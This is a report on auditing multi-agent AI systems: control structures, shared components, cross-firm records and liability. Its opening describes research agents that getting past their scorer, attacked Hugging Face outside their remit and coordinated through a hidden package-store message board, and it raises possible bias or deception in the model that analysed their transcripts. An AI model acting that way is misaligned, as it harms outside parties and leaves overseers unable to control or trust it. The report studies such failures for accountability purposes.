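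Wijk and colleagues also worry that GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis was biased. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack had run on the same model. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis but aren't confident they would have caught it.

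Even ordinary classification errors could distort an estimate of who gave the orders. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 messages are real assignments, and that a classifier finds 80% of them but also flags 5% of the other messages. It will flag 48 real assignments and 47 messages that aren't assignments. If one agent's messages are easier to recognise as assignments, that agent's share will look too large. An auditor could estimate these error rates by having people label a random sample of messages without seeing the classifier's labels.

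The investigators also lacked the time to read and use much of the analysis from two of the model's searches. Those searches covered team structures and large joint projects, which bear directly on who directed whom.

### Was the investigation independent?

Shortly before the investigation, METR had described what outside researchers would need for a thorough inquiry, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The investigators received only part of what METR had described.

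| METR's proposal | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts and the board's entries, but no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers in some depth |
| Searches of the training data | None, since the causes in training were out of scope |

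OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven agreed questions. It could redact any non-public information, and it allowed the investigators to quote only thirty excerpts of the agents' reasoning word for word. Critics objected that an inquiry isn't independent if the company under investigation chooses the dates, can remove text and decides whether to invite the same investigators back.

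The investigators reply that they took no payment, although they used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where their report notes it. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgement while drafting and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their findings.

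The investigators defend the completeness of their data fairly convincingly. When they reported that the first transcripts covered a minority of the activity, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much fuller set. But the limit on the transcripts' dates makes it hard to tell where the coordination began. The investigators saw only one transcript from before OpenAI wiped the earlier board, and in it an agent already seems to describe another agent as coordinating.

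### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI's technical report covers a longer period and describes message boards that agents made during training in May. However, its narrative often attributes a step only to "an internal-only research agent", so readers can't tell which steps the same agent took. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a review, also criticizes the report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning.

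OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" as one of four causes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI*. The reasons the 100 agents stated only partly support this. Most already had the goal of getting past the scorer because of their own tasks, and seem to have taken mainly a new method from the board.

OpenAI ran something close to a swap test of the agents' instructions. In preliminary experiments, it gave a model the instructions and surrounding software that its Codex product uses, and the model's tendency to compromise outside systems fell to less than 1% of its previous level. An agent's initial instructions therefore seem to strongly influence whether it attacks anything, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of orders from other agents.

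The company also had evidence of the agents' communication well before the attack. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were using the package store as a message board. The on-call team decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't recognise at the time why the messages mattered. The company did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

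## When does the line between central and distributed control break down?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were designed without an orchestrator, yet some of them became coordinators while they ran. Conversely, a central component can shape a group of agents during development and no longer be present when the group is audited. In such cases, "central" and "distributed" are both partly right, and an auditor who relies on the system diagram may look for control in the wrong place.

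### A centre that exists only during training

Developers can train a group of agents together and then run them apart. Reinforcement-learning researchers worked this out before language-model agents existed, for teams that share one reward but whose members each see only part of the situation. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) found that two obvious approaches did badly: letting each agent learn alone from the team's reward, and training a single central agent to make every choice. The paper's alternative gives each agent a score for each of its possible actions, and trains the scores so that their sum predicts the team's eventual reward:

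Q_tot = Q₁ + Q₂

Suppose the refund shop's policy agent can decide a case immediately or ask for proof, and the checking agent can run a quick or full check. The numbers in brackets are the agents' own scores after training, and the cells contain the sums.

| | Quick check (1) | Full check (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at once (2) | 3 | 5 |
| Ask for proof (5) | 6 | 8 |

The best joint choice is worth 8, and the agents can find it without seeing the table. Asking for proof adds 3 points whatever the checking agent does, and a full check adds 2 points whatever the policy agent does. So each agent picks its own highest score, as *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains. Each agent keeps its own network after training, according to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), so nothing needs to calculate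 the sum any more.

A sum of individual agents' scores can't represent the team's reward on every task. Suppose a team of two agents earns 10 if exactly one of them writes to the customer, and 0 if both or neither do. Each agent has one score for writing and one for not writing, which makes four scores. The two cases worth 0 together use each score once, so the four scores must total 0. The two cases worth 10 also use each score once, so the same four scores would have to total 20, which is a contradiction.

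Value decomposition is now mostly background for language-model agents. Several recent methods instead use a critic, a separate model that estimates how well the team is doing during training. In *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025), the critic receives the full transcript, tool logs and unfinished work. After training, each agent receives only the current piece of work, a short summary from the other roles and some recent history. *L2M-AID* (2025), which trains agents to defend industrial systems against cyberattacks, discards the critic once training converges.

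*History Matters* (2026) describes MAGRPO, which fine-tunes several language models together using feedback on the group's work, and two other methods, CoLLM-CC and CoLLM-DC, of which only CoLLM-CC has a central critic. *ACPO* (2026) describes methods that train one joint policy and then distil it by training separate agents to imitate their parts of it before they run. A trained orchestrator, by contrast, stays in place at run time, as the controller does in *Controlling Performance and Budget of a Centralized Multi-agent LLM System* (2025).

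A critic that judges joint actions can teach the agents to divide the work, so that the policy agent always writes to the customer and the checking agent never does. An auditor of the running system would then find two agents that never collide, with no message between them and no written rule. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) writes the behaviour of such a team as a product, which for two agents is

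π(a₁, a₂ | h₁, h₂) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂)

Each agent chooses its action a using only its own history h, which includes any messages it has received. The agents are therefore independent at the moment of choice, but the same training process may have produced both of their policies, π₁ and π₂.

The diagram can therefore hide an important dependency. Suppose 20 of every 100 borderline claims are fraudulent, and the policy agent trained alongside a checking agent that caught 18 of them. The policy agent may have learned to approve nearly everything, since that did little harm. If the shop later installs a cheaper checking agent that catches only 10, the number of fraudulent refunds rises from 2 to 10. The trace will show the policy agent approving them, but not that its leniency was safe with the earlier checking agent. To find the cause, an auditor also needs to know which versions of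 the other agents the policy agent trained with.

### Peers built from the same parts

Agents can also act alike without exchanging messages because they share a model, a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) or a vendor's service. Suppose ten shops each use a policy agent that gets 10% of unusual cases wrong. If the agents come from different suppliers and err independently, on average one shop gets each case wrong, and all ten almost never do. If the shops use the same model and prompt, and the model always gives the same answer to a given case, all ten get the same 10% of cases wrong. The average error rate is 10% in both situations, so an auditor who watches only the average will miss the difference.

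An auditor who notices that the agents act alike may suspect that they are secretly communicating. To test this, the auditor can run the agents separately. If they still act alike on the same cases, they don't need to communicate to do so. The auditor can then change the model for half of them and see whether the halves diverge. Replacing one agent at a time would show only that each agent controls its own decisions.

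Adding a supervisor doesn't necessarily help because, like an orchestrator, it may share the workers' blind spots. Bisconti and colleagues warn that several supervisors can also fail together, and recommend both more layers of oversight and more varied sources of it.

### RealPage and the landlords

A US dispute over apartment rents shows how courts have handled a shared component. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department said the software used nonpublic information from competing landlords and had features that limited price cuts and aligned competitors' prices. WSOC-TV reports that North Carolina's attorney general alleged landlords used it to set rents for about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas.

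A diagram of landlords as independent competitors would leave out the RealPage software that many of them used. But the Justice Department also alleged that competing managers shared sensitive information at meetings RealPage hosted, so the case isn't a pure example of coordination without messages.

The federal government settled with RealPage. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) has separate rules for training the software's models and for running them:

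| Stage | Main limits on other owners' nonpublic data |
|---|---|
| Training | The data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from active leases. The models can't identify geographic effects more precisely than by state. |
| Running | The software can't use the data at all, apart from narrow exceptions, for instance for properties with little history of their own. |

The judgment also requires RealPage to retrain the affected models, because a rule covering only the running software would have let the company remove competitors' data from the live system but keep a model that had already learned from it. A court-appointed monitor can inspect the code and obtain documents about how the models are trained and how the software sets prices.

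Another clause restricts the common component itself. RealPage sometimes uses a "synthetic curve", an estimate of supply or demand made without any private data. The clause bars it from using the same curve for different owners' properties in the same urban area. Two landlords with the same curve could respond to a fall in demand in the same way even if neither had any information about the other.

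The software controls rents only to the extent that landlords follow its recommendations. The judgment bars RealPage from rewarding users for accepting them and requires any automatic acceptance to stay within limits that each user sets.

A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage denies wrongdoing, and Fortune (2025) reports that the deal requires no damages or admission. In October 2026, a court gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million in a separate class action brought by renters (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). Landlords are paying the settlements and also deny wrongdoing. The official website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, does not list RealPage among the settling defendants.

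The RealPage dispute is continuing, although the headline of Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, suggests it is over. Several states are still suing RealPage, and a court recently refused to dismiss their case, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026). The settlements changed how the software works without establishing whether its earlier use was illegal.

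Courts have also not settled how far the law can restrict shared pricing software that uses only public data. New York barred landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that performs a "coordinating function". In September 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of that provision, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) explains. The court thought the provision probably restricted protected speech too broadly, particularly because it did not distinguish between public and nonpublic data. The state has asked the court to reconsider.

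### Whoever writes the rules

A group may have no coordinator and still follow rules that one person wrote. Suppose three of the shop's agents vote on each borderline refund, and each independently votes yes 60% of the time. The table shows the share of refunds approved under three voting rules, and how that share changes if the auditor replaces one agent with an extreme version.

| Votes needed | Original agents | One agent always says no | One agent always says yes |
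|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 22% | 0% | 36% |
| Any two | 65% | 36% | 84% |
| Any one | 94% | 84% | 100% |

When two votes are needed, replacing a single agent can move the approval rate anywhere from 36% to 84%. Changing the voting rule while keeping the same agents can move it from 22% to 94%, so an auditor who swapped only agents would miss the larger effect.

The order of voting can matter just as much. Suppose the agents rank three outcomes like this:

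| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Refund | Store credit | Refusal |
| Policy | Store credit | Refusal | Refund |
| Checking | Refusal | Refund | Store credit |

The three agents vote on two of the outcomes, then on the winner and the third. A refund beats store credit by two votes to one, store credit beats a refusal, and a refusal beats a refund. So if the agents vote according to their rankings, whichever outcome the developer saves for the last vote wins. This depends on the agents disagreeing in a particular way. If all three ran on the same model and ranked the outcomes identically, the order would make no difference.

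Other rules influence a group of agents less visibly. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* uses a "handoff clock" that encourages agents to pass work on and a message budget that makes them choose what to say. Neither would appear as an agent in a diagram, but both could affect whether the checking agent mentions a minor doubt.

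Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further and argue that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to fill a role, as in a courtroom where anyone suitable can be the judge. Their essay includes no experiment that tests this. The claim seems right about the order of events, which a protocol can fix no matter which agents fill the roles, but wrong about which refunds the policy agent approves.

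### What earlier agents leave behind

A shared medium, such as a file store, lets an agent influence others long after it has stopped running. Suppose the shop's policy agents share a file of past decisions. For each borderline case, an agent picks an earlier decision at random, decides the new case the same way and adds it to the file.

If the file starts with one approval and one refusal, the long-run approval rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. Out of 100 identical shops, about ten would settle above 90% and ten below 10%, although no agent's instructions favour either answer. If someone starts the file with nine approvals and one refusal, the long-run rate averages 90% across shops.

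An auditor who compared the agents in two of these shops would find no difference, and would have to keep the agents fixed and swap the file to see its effect. Real agents weigh their notes in more complicated ways than copying one at random, so the effect could be weaker, or stronger if an early note reads like an instruction. Bisconti and colleagues describe this kind of risk, where one model accepts a directive in another model's output as a valid command.

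They also point out that private data can leak through shared memory even if every agent stays within its access limits. One agent might note a customer's postcode and another her date of birth, and the two together may identify her. Tracing such leaks requires the file store to record who read each entry as well as who wrote it.

### A centre inside, a peer outside

Whether control is central also depends on where the auditor draws the boundary. The shop's orchestrator gives orders to four agents within the shop, but it also deals with a courier's agent, a bank's agent and perhaps the customer's own assistant, none of which takes orders from it.

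Suppose the courier's agent reports that the parcel arrived on the 3rd, but it actually arrived on the 5th. The orchestrator counts 32 days instead of 30 and refuses the refund. The shop's internal diagram makes the orchestrator look responsible for the refusal, although the courier's date determined it. A diagram of only the outside exchange would show the whole shop as a single box, hiding the instruction to refuse late refund requests.

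The levels can also change during a run. Evans and colleagues describe agents that start copies of themselves, give them subtasks and combine the results. These copies can start groups of their own. The policy agent could then appear as a worker in the shop's diagram while orchestrating ten temporary copies of itself. An auditor should ask whether any box in the diagram stands for more than one agent.

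### Learned parts inside scripts, and scripts from learned agents

The distinction between scripted and learned control breaks down in similar ways. Many systems consist of a fixed workflow in which language models carry out the steps. As with a written protocol, anyone can read the order of the steps, but a vendor's update to the policy agent's model could change which refunds the shop approves without changing the workflow code.

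Bădică and colleagues contrast language models with older expert systems, which applied explicit if-then rules. Developers could trace an expert system's reasoning step by step and add rules permanently, but the system failed on questions its rules didn't cover. A language model has no equivalent way to store a new fact reliably. A correction in the policy agent's prompt lasts only for that session, so a shop has a reason to put lasting corrections into code or shared notes.

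A learned agent may write that code. Suppose a language model studies a year of refunds and writes the rule "refuse returns after 30 days unless the customer has proof of illness". An ordinary program then applies the rule to every case. An auditor can read and test the rule, which is an advantage over a decision hidden in a model's weights. But reading it won't reveal why the model wrote that rule or what the model would write next year.

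The swap test can also mislead here. If the auditor replaces the model after it has written the rule, the refunds don't change, because the program keeps applying that rule. The model then seems to have no control over refunds, although its rule determined all of them. The auditor should instead have the old and new models each write the rule many times from the same records, then compare the resulting refunds.

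### Should auditors drop the categories?

One option is to map the influences within a system instead of labeling it central or distributed. The map would include every agent, shared file, common model and rule, with an arrow wherever changing one thing changes another. Bisconti and colleagues propose something similar. They describe test environments that record which agents interact and measure each agent's influence, and they suggest measuring how quickly an error reaches half the agents. They present the framework as conceptual and leave experiments for future work.

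In principle, a complete map of influence would include everything the simpler categories miss. But a map built from a message log shows only contact, which isn't the same as influence. The log may omit a discarded critic, a shared vendor and the developer who chose the voting rule.

Measuring real influence requires swap tests, which take many runs. A system of twelve components has 132 possible directed links between them. Swapping each component once, with 300 runs per swap and 300 of the original system, takes 3,900 runs, which is enough to detect a rise from 20% to 30% in one behaviour. Swapping every pair of components would add 19,800 runs. If a critic was discarded after training, testing its influence requires training the agents again.

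The alternative is to keep the categories of central and distributed control but apply them separately to design, training and running. Some researchers already do this for training and running. *MARLEM* (2026), a simulator for local electricity markets, compares central control in both stages, in training only, and in neither. The RealPage judgment also separates training from running.

Labels for each stage miss a shared file or a common vendor unless the auditor asks about them, and agents that keep learning while in use blur the line between training and running. But labelling takes a few questions, while mapping influences takes thousands of runs, so labelling is probably the better place to start. Auditors can then map influences when a particular behaviour is in dispute.

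Take a version of the refund service with no orchestrator, whose developers trained the four agents together and wrote one payment rule by hand:

| Stage | Central or distributed? | Scripted or learned? | What the auditor should ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Central. One team chose the roles and the rule that payment needs an approval and a clearance. | Scripted | The rules, their earlier versions and who wrote them |
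| Training | Central. One critic read all four agents' work, and one reward scored the team. | Learned | The reward, the training cases and the saved versions of the agents and critic |
| Running | Distributed. Each agent acts on what it receives, but all four use one vendor's model and one file of case notes. | Learned choices within the scripted payment rule | The messages, the model versions, and a record of who read and wrote each note |

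An auditor can use the table to decide where to look first when something goes wrong. If approvals of late returns jumped last Tuesday, the auditor could start with changes to the vendor's model and the case notes. If approvals have been too high since the service opened, the reward and the training cases are more likely causes.

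## Who keeps the records and who answers when agents belong to different firms?

The shop could give an auditor every record listed above because it ran all four agents itself. Suppose the shop, company X, now also uses agents run by other firms. Its orchestrator looks for an agent to check a customer's hospital letter and picks one run by company Y, which verifies documents. Y's agent accepts the letter and asks an agent run by company Z, which handles payments, to send the refund. The customer returned one $90 item, but Z's agent refunds the whole $240 order. X wants to know what went wrong and who should bear the extra $150.

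### What to record at each handover

An investigator needs the same seven things at both handovers. For the one from Y to Z, they would be:

| Record | In this case | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which copy of Y's agent sent the task and which copy of Z's agent accepted it | Whose agents acted |
| Authority | X's permission: "refund one item, up to $90" | Whether the payment was within limits |
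| Message as sent | Y's copy of the request | Whether Y left out the limit |
| Message as received | Z's copy of the request | Whether the text changed on the way |
| Model version | The model and instructions behind each agent | Whether anyone can rerun the step |
| Time | When Y sent the request and when Z paid | Whether Z paid after X had cancelled |
| Result | The $240 payment and Z's report to Y | Who could have noticed the error, and when |

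*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers that distinguish individual copies of an agent, since a firm may be running fifty copies of the same model.

Typical logs contain less than this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample record for a handover between agents, with the caller, the recipient, the time, the permissions, the outcome and a link to the task that led to this one. It has no field for the model version, either copy of the message or the task description, although the book says every log must include the task description. In this case the record would show that Z completed a payment task for Y, but not what had happened to the $90 limit.

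Many firms can't trace agents' actions even within their own systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites an industry survey in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all environments. The paper infers that accountability is missing in about three-quarters of deployments. That overstates the result, because the remaining 72% would include any firm that can trace actions in most of its systems but not all.

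### Why three complete logs may not explain the outcome

Suppose all three firms hand over everything they have. Y's copy of the request includes the $90 limit, and Z's copy doesn't. Software between the two firms may have dropped the limit, or one of the firms may have edited its log. The logs alone can't show which happened.

A receipt signed by Z for the exact text of the message would settle the dispute about the limit, though it wouldn't show whether Z's agent took the limit into account. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) describes a bundle of evidence that firms save for each message, which a reviewer can check later without access to anyone's live systems. The reviewer's software accepts that a message arrived only if the recipient signed for it, even if the sender's log shows it was sent.

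Alshammari and Bahsi tested a prototype on 1,200 bundles from invented healthcare cases. In a separate test, it rejected all 17 faulty examples. The researchers designed the faults themselves, so the results show that the checks work as intended, but not how many real disputes they would resolve.

The logs may also match on every event without showing which permission an agent was using. Suppose X had given Y's agent two jobs that afternoon. One was to refund a single item, up to $90, and the other was to correct billing errors on customers' accounts, up to $500. The $240 payment exceeded the agent's authority if it was part of the first job, but not if it was part of the second. Unless someone recorded at the time which job the payment was for, the logs could be identical in both cases.

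*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves a general version of this. Let R be the true assignment of events to permissions. If neither the recorded details of the events nor the causal links between them depend on R, then some other assignment R′ fits exactly the same logs, and no analysis can tell the two apart. The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. Real logs often break that assumption because they contain clues, such as an order number that belongs to only one job. The theorem is sound, but the paper's six-event illustration of it fails because the two assignments it compares put the same three events under the first permission.

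The proposed remedy is a gateway that attaches a permission's identifier to each tool call as it happens and records when one permission derives from another. A session number isn't enough, because retries and helper agents can spread one job over several sessions. When a job crosses firms, X, Y and Z would all have to carry the same identifier.

Records can also be complete and consistent but false. In *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, Li and Xia (2026) propose that firms attach signed statements about authority, decisions and results to a shared description of the task, without deleting earlier ones. A firm that has to rely on these statements can accept them, reject them, mark the matter as uncertain or send it to an adjudicator the firms agreed on in advance. A signature proves who made a statement but not that it is true, and Li and Xia acknowledge that firms acting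 together could present a consistent but false account. They have not built or tested the design.

Finally, even if everyone agrees that Z never received the limit, they may not know whether Z's agent would have obeyed it. Only Z can find out, by rerunning the agent with the limit restored. X therefore needs a contract that gives it the right to such tests as well as to the logs.

### What the law requires so far

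The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks, monitor the system after sale and oversee its use. The article gives a detailed minimum list only for certain biometric identification systems, which must log the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. It doesn't mention handovers between agents. Other articles require providers and users to keep logs for at least six months, but only those under their own control.

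These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them. The change took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the AI Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. An ordinary refund service would probably not count as high-risk.

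*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI systems share high-risk work, logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls won't be enough to comply with Article 12, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor delegation. Article 12 is broadly worded, and this is one reading of it. The argument applies at least as well to a task that passes through three firms.

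California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as AB 316 and in effect since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Baker Botts, a law firm, describes the prohibition as narrow. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and, according to a machine-generated summary by AGORA, a database of AI legislation, can point to the fault of others. Z could therefore blame Y for leaving out the limit, but couldn't argue that its own agent acted autonomously. AB 316 doesn't require anyone to keep the log that would show which of them is right.

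### Do existing liability rules fit?

In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan argues that these laws assume a single AI system, and that older liability doctrines also fit badly when an orchestrator picks its partners while it runs. In that case, nobody at X chose Y or Z. She objects that AB 316 doesn't specify which of the three firms loses the defence. The text seems to cover every firm that developed, modified or used the AI in question, though it is less clear whether X "used" Z's agent if nobody at X had heard of Z.

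She discusses three doctrines:

- **Component parts.** In US product law, a company that assembles a product generally answers for how the parts work together, while the maker of a sound part usually doesn't. Srinivasan says this assumes that someone chose the parts in advance. But the developer of X's orchestrator did choose to let it pick partners, and could have limited it to an approved list. A court could treat that as a design decision like any other. A bigger obstacle is that product liability mainly covers injury and damage to property, so a lost $150 would normally be a matter of contract.
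- **Employer liability.** Srinivasan says this requires a principal who authorized the agent's specific actions, which is too strict. Employers can be liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even by doing something the employer had forbidden. The real difficulty is that an AI agent isn't a legal person, and that Y is more like an independent contractor, whose mistakes X doesn't usually answer for. X may still be liable for choosing a contractor carelessly, and a court could ask whether its orchestrator chose with reasonable care.
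- **Joint liability.** Srinivasan argues that courts need to know what each developer contributed before they can divide the blame. But when several wrongdoers cause a single harm that nobody can divide, courts can often hold each liable for the whole and leave them to settle up afterwards. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who couldn't prove whose shot had hit him. California's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that it wasn't his. This helps only if the claimant can show that all the defendants were careless. If Y behaved properly and Z didn't, the claimant still needs evidence of that.

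The doctrines seem more adaptable than Srinivasan suggests. Courts already deal with subcontractors the customer never chose, and X, Y and Z can agree in advance who pays for which kind of error. Her point about evidence is stronger, because no doctrine helps much if nobody can show what passed between the firms or even which firms took part.

She proposes mandatory logs at every handover, verifiable identities that link each agent to its developer, and explicit rules for dividing liability. One option is to presume that the orchestrator's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. That developer would then have a strong reason to keep good records and choose partners carefully. It could also have to pay for a mistake that only Y could have prevented, unless its contracts let it recover the money.

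### The Accountability Horizon theorem

A more radical claim is that, beyond a certain level of autonomy, no division of responsibility can be legitimate. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present this as a theorem about groups of people and AI agents that influence one another. Each participant i gets a share ρᵢ of the responsibility for an outcome, and the shares must meet four conditions:

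1. Only participants who had a causal effect on the outcome get a share.
2. No share exceeds the participant's foresight: ρᵢ ≤ κᵢ, where κᵢ is the probability of the outcome given the participant's action and what they knew at the time.
3. At least one participant has a share above some minimum.
4. The shares add up to 1.

In this measure, an AI agent's combined autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is how often the agent acts in ways its human supervisor would not approve, and the second is how much of its belief state the supervisor's beliefs don't explain. An agent that scores 0.8 and 0.9 has a combined autonomy of 0.72. Λ is the lowest combined autonomy among the AI agents that belong to a loop of influence containing at least one person.

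The theorem also needs three assumptions. Each agent's behaviour must be a mixture of a human-aligned part and an autonomous part. Participants must have some foresight of an outcome exactly when they have some effect on it. And the influences around each loop must settle into a single stable state. If k is the number of participants in the smallest such loop, the conclusion is that no shares can meet all four conditions when

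Λ > 1 − 1/k

The proof starts from outcomes that depend only on the participants in the loop. By condition 1, only those participants can have shares of the responsibility. Each of them has to predict agents that are partly unpredictable, so Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody's foresight exceeds 1 − Λ. By condition 2, nobody's share does either, so the shares of k participants total at most k(1 − Λ). With three participants and Λ = 0.7, the total is at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. At least a tenth of the responsibility then belongs to nobody, which violates condition 4.

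The theorem doesn't cover the refund chain as described, because the task passes one way from X to Z. It would cover the chain if, for example, an employee at X reviewed the payments and the agents adapted to the reviews.

A critic would most likely reject condition 2. Suppose someone alone on a roof drops a brick, knowing it has a 5% chance of hitting a passer-by, and it does. Condition 2 limits that person's responsibility to 5%, leaving the other 95% with nobody. The conditions conflict here even though the case involves no AI and no loop, and the paper claims that arrangements without such loops are always governable. Most legal systems would hold the person fully responsible for taking an unjustified risk. Foreseeability usually determines whether someone is liable at all, but doesn't cap their share at the probability of harm.

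The step that limits foresight to 1 − Λ also has a gap. If a group of agents pays the wrong amount in 90% of cases, anyone can predict a wrong payment with 90% confidence, however opaque the agents are. An appendix to the paper includes this base rate in a related bound, but the main proof leaves it out. If three participants each have foresight of 0.9, the shares could total as much as 2.7, and the proof no longer reaches a contradiction.

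Tibebu and Shemtaga report that all 3,000 simulated groups behaved as the theorem predicts. But the simulations calculate the unassigned share from the theorem's own formula, so they check the code rather than the theory, and the researchers claim only internal consistency. None of their three main worked examples is above the threshold. They also point out that courts can already use joint liability to hold several parties responsible for one harm. Each party can then be held liable for the whole harm, so the shares don't have to add up to 1.

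### The US Consolidated Audit Trail

Records of US share trading were also scattered across firms, so regulators made every firm report to one database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. The SEC ordered it in 2012, after the 2010 market crash showed how long it took to piece those records together. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020.

For each order in shares or listed options, firms report when they receive it, pass it on, change it, cancel it or carry it out. If one broker routes an order to another, the first reports sending it and the second reports receiving it. The database then matches the two reports and returns mismatches to the firms for correction. Brokers must also keep their electronic systems' clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. A similar rule for agents would have exposed the missing $90 limit the next day, provided the reports included the text of the request or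 a fingerprint computed from it.

In 2016 the SEC expected the trail to cost the industry about $2.4 billion to set up and $1.7 billion a year to run, including the firms' own reporting systems. By 2025 the central database alone cost roughly $250 million a year, several times its original estimate.

Brokers and exchanges have fought over who should pay. In 2023 the SEC approved splitting the cost among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange, and allowed exchanges to pass their share on to brokers. A federal appeals court struck down that decision in July 2025.

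The other main dispute was over privacy. Critics sued over what they called mass surveillance of investors, and warned that hackers would target the database. The SEC dropped the plan to collect Social Security numbers in 2020, and in February 2025 it exempted firms from reporting customers' names, addresses and years of birth. Later that year it began a broader review of the trail's scope and cost, while firms continued to report.

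A similar system for AI agents would be harder to build. A share order has a few standard fields, while a request between agents may be free text with a hospital letter attached. One regulator has authority over all US share brokers, but X, Y and Z may be in different industries and countries. Even the share-trading trail has a gap of this kind because it doesn't cover futures, so the large E-Mini sale that preceded the 2010 crash would not appear in it.

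A cheaper design might leave the messages with the firms and send only identifiers, times and fingerprints of the text to a shared register. Matching fingerprints would show that Y and Z hold the same text, but not that the text was honest. If a firm later deleted its copy, nobody could recover the message from the fingerprint.

### Which standards for agents exist?

Official standards bodies have published several standards that firms could use for these records, but none of those below was written specifically for AI agents. Most of the work aimed at agents is at an earlier stage or comes from industry projects.

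| Status | Body | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Published standards | W3C, the web standards body | Verifiable Credentials (signed claims about someone or something), Decentralized Identifiers, PROV (records of where data came from) and Trace Context (identifiers that follow a request between systems) |
| Published standard | IETF, the internet standards body | OAuth Token Exchange (2020), which lets an access token name who is acting for whom |
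| Government guidance | Singapore | A governance framework for AI agents, launched in January 2026 |
| Early official work | NIST, the US standards institute | An agent standards initiative, announced in February 2026, and a concept paper on agent identity and authorization |
| Early discussion | A W3C community group | Open protocols for agent identity and discovery |
| Industry specification | OpenTelemetry, an open-source project | Conventions for tracing agents' actions and tool calls |

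Srinivasan describes the agent-specific work in this table. NIST's concept paper considers how to adapt existing identity standards but sets no requirements. W3C community groups can publish reports, but these are not W3C standards. OpenTelemetry's conventions can be used, although the project still labelled them as under development in 2025.

The OAuth standard comes closest to recording a chain like the one from X to Z. A token can name the current agent and the agents that acted before it, so Z could receive a token that names Y's agent as the current one and X's orchestrator as an earlier one. But under the standard, earlier agents are listed for information only, and Z should not use them to decide whether to allow the request. The chain would help an investigator afterwards, but it would not enforce X's $90 limit. Y would have to pass that limit on in the token's permissions.

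Identity is also unsettled in the agents' own protocols. Under A2A, agents advertise what they can do on "Agent Cards", and Xiong and colleagues list validating these cards at scale as an open problem. Until someone solves it, X's orchestrator may pick a partner based on a card that nobody has checked.
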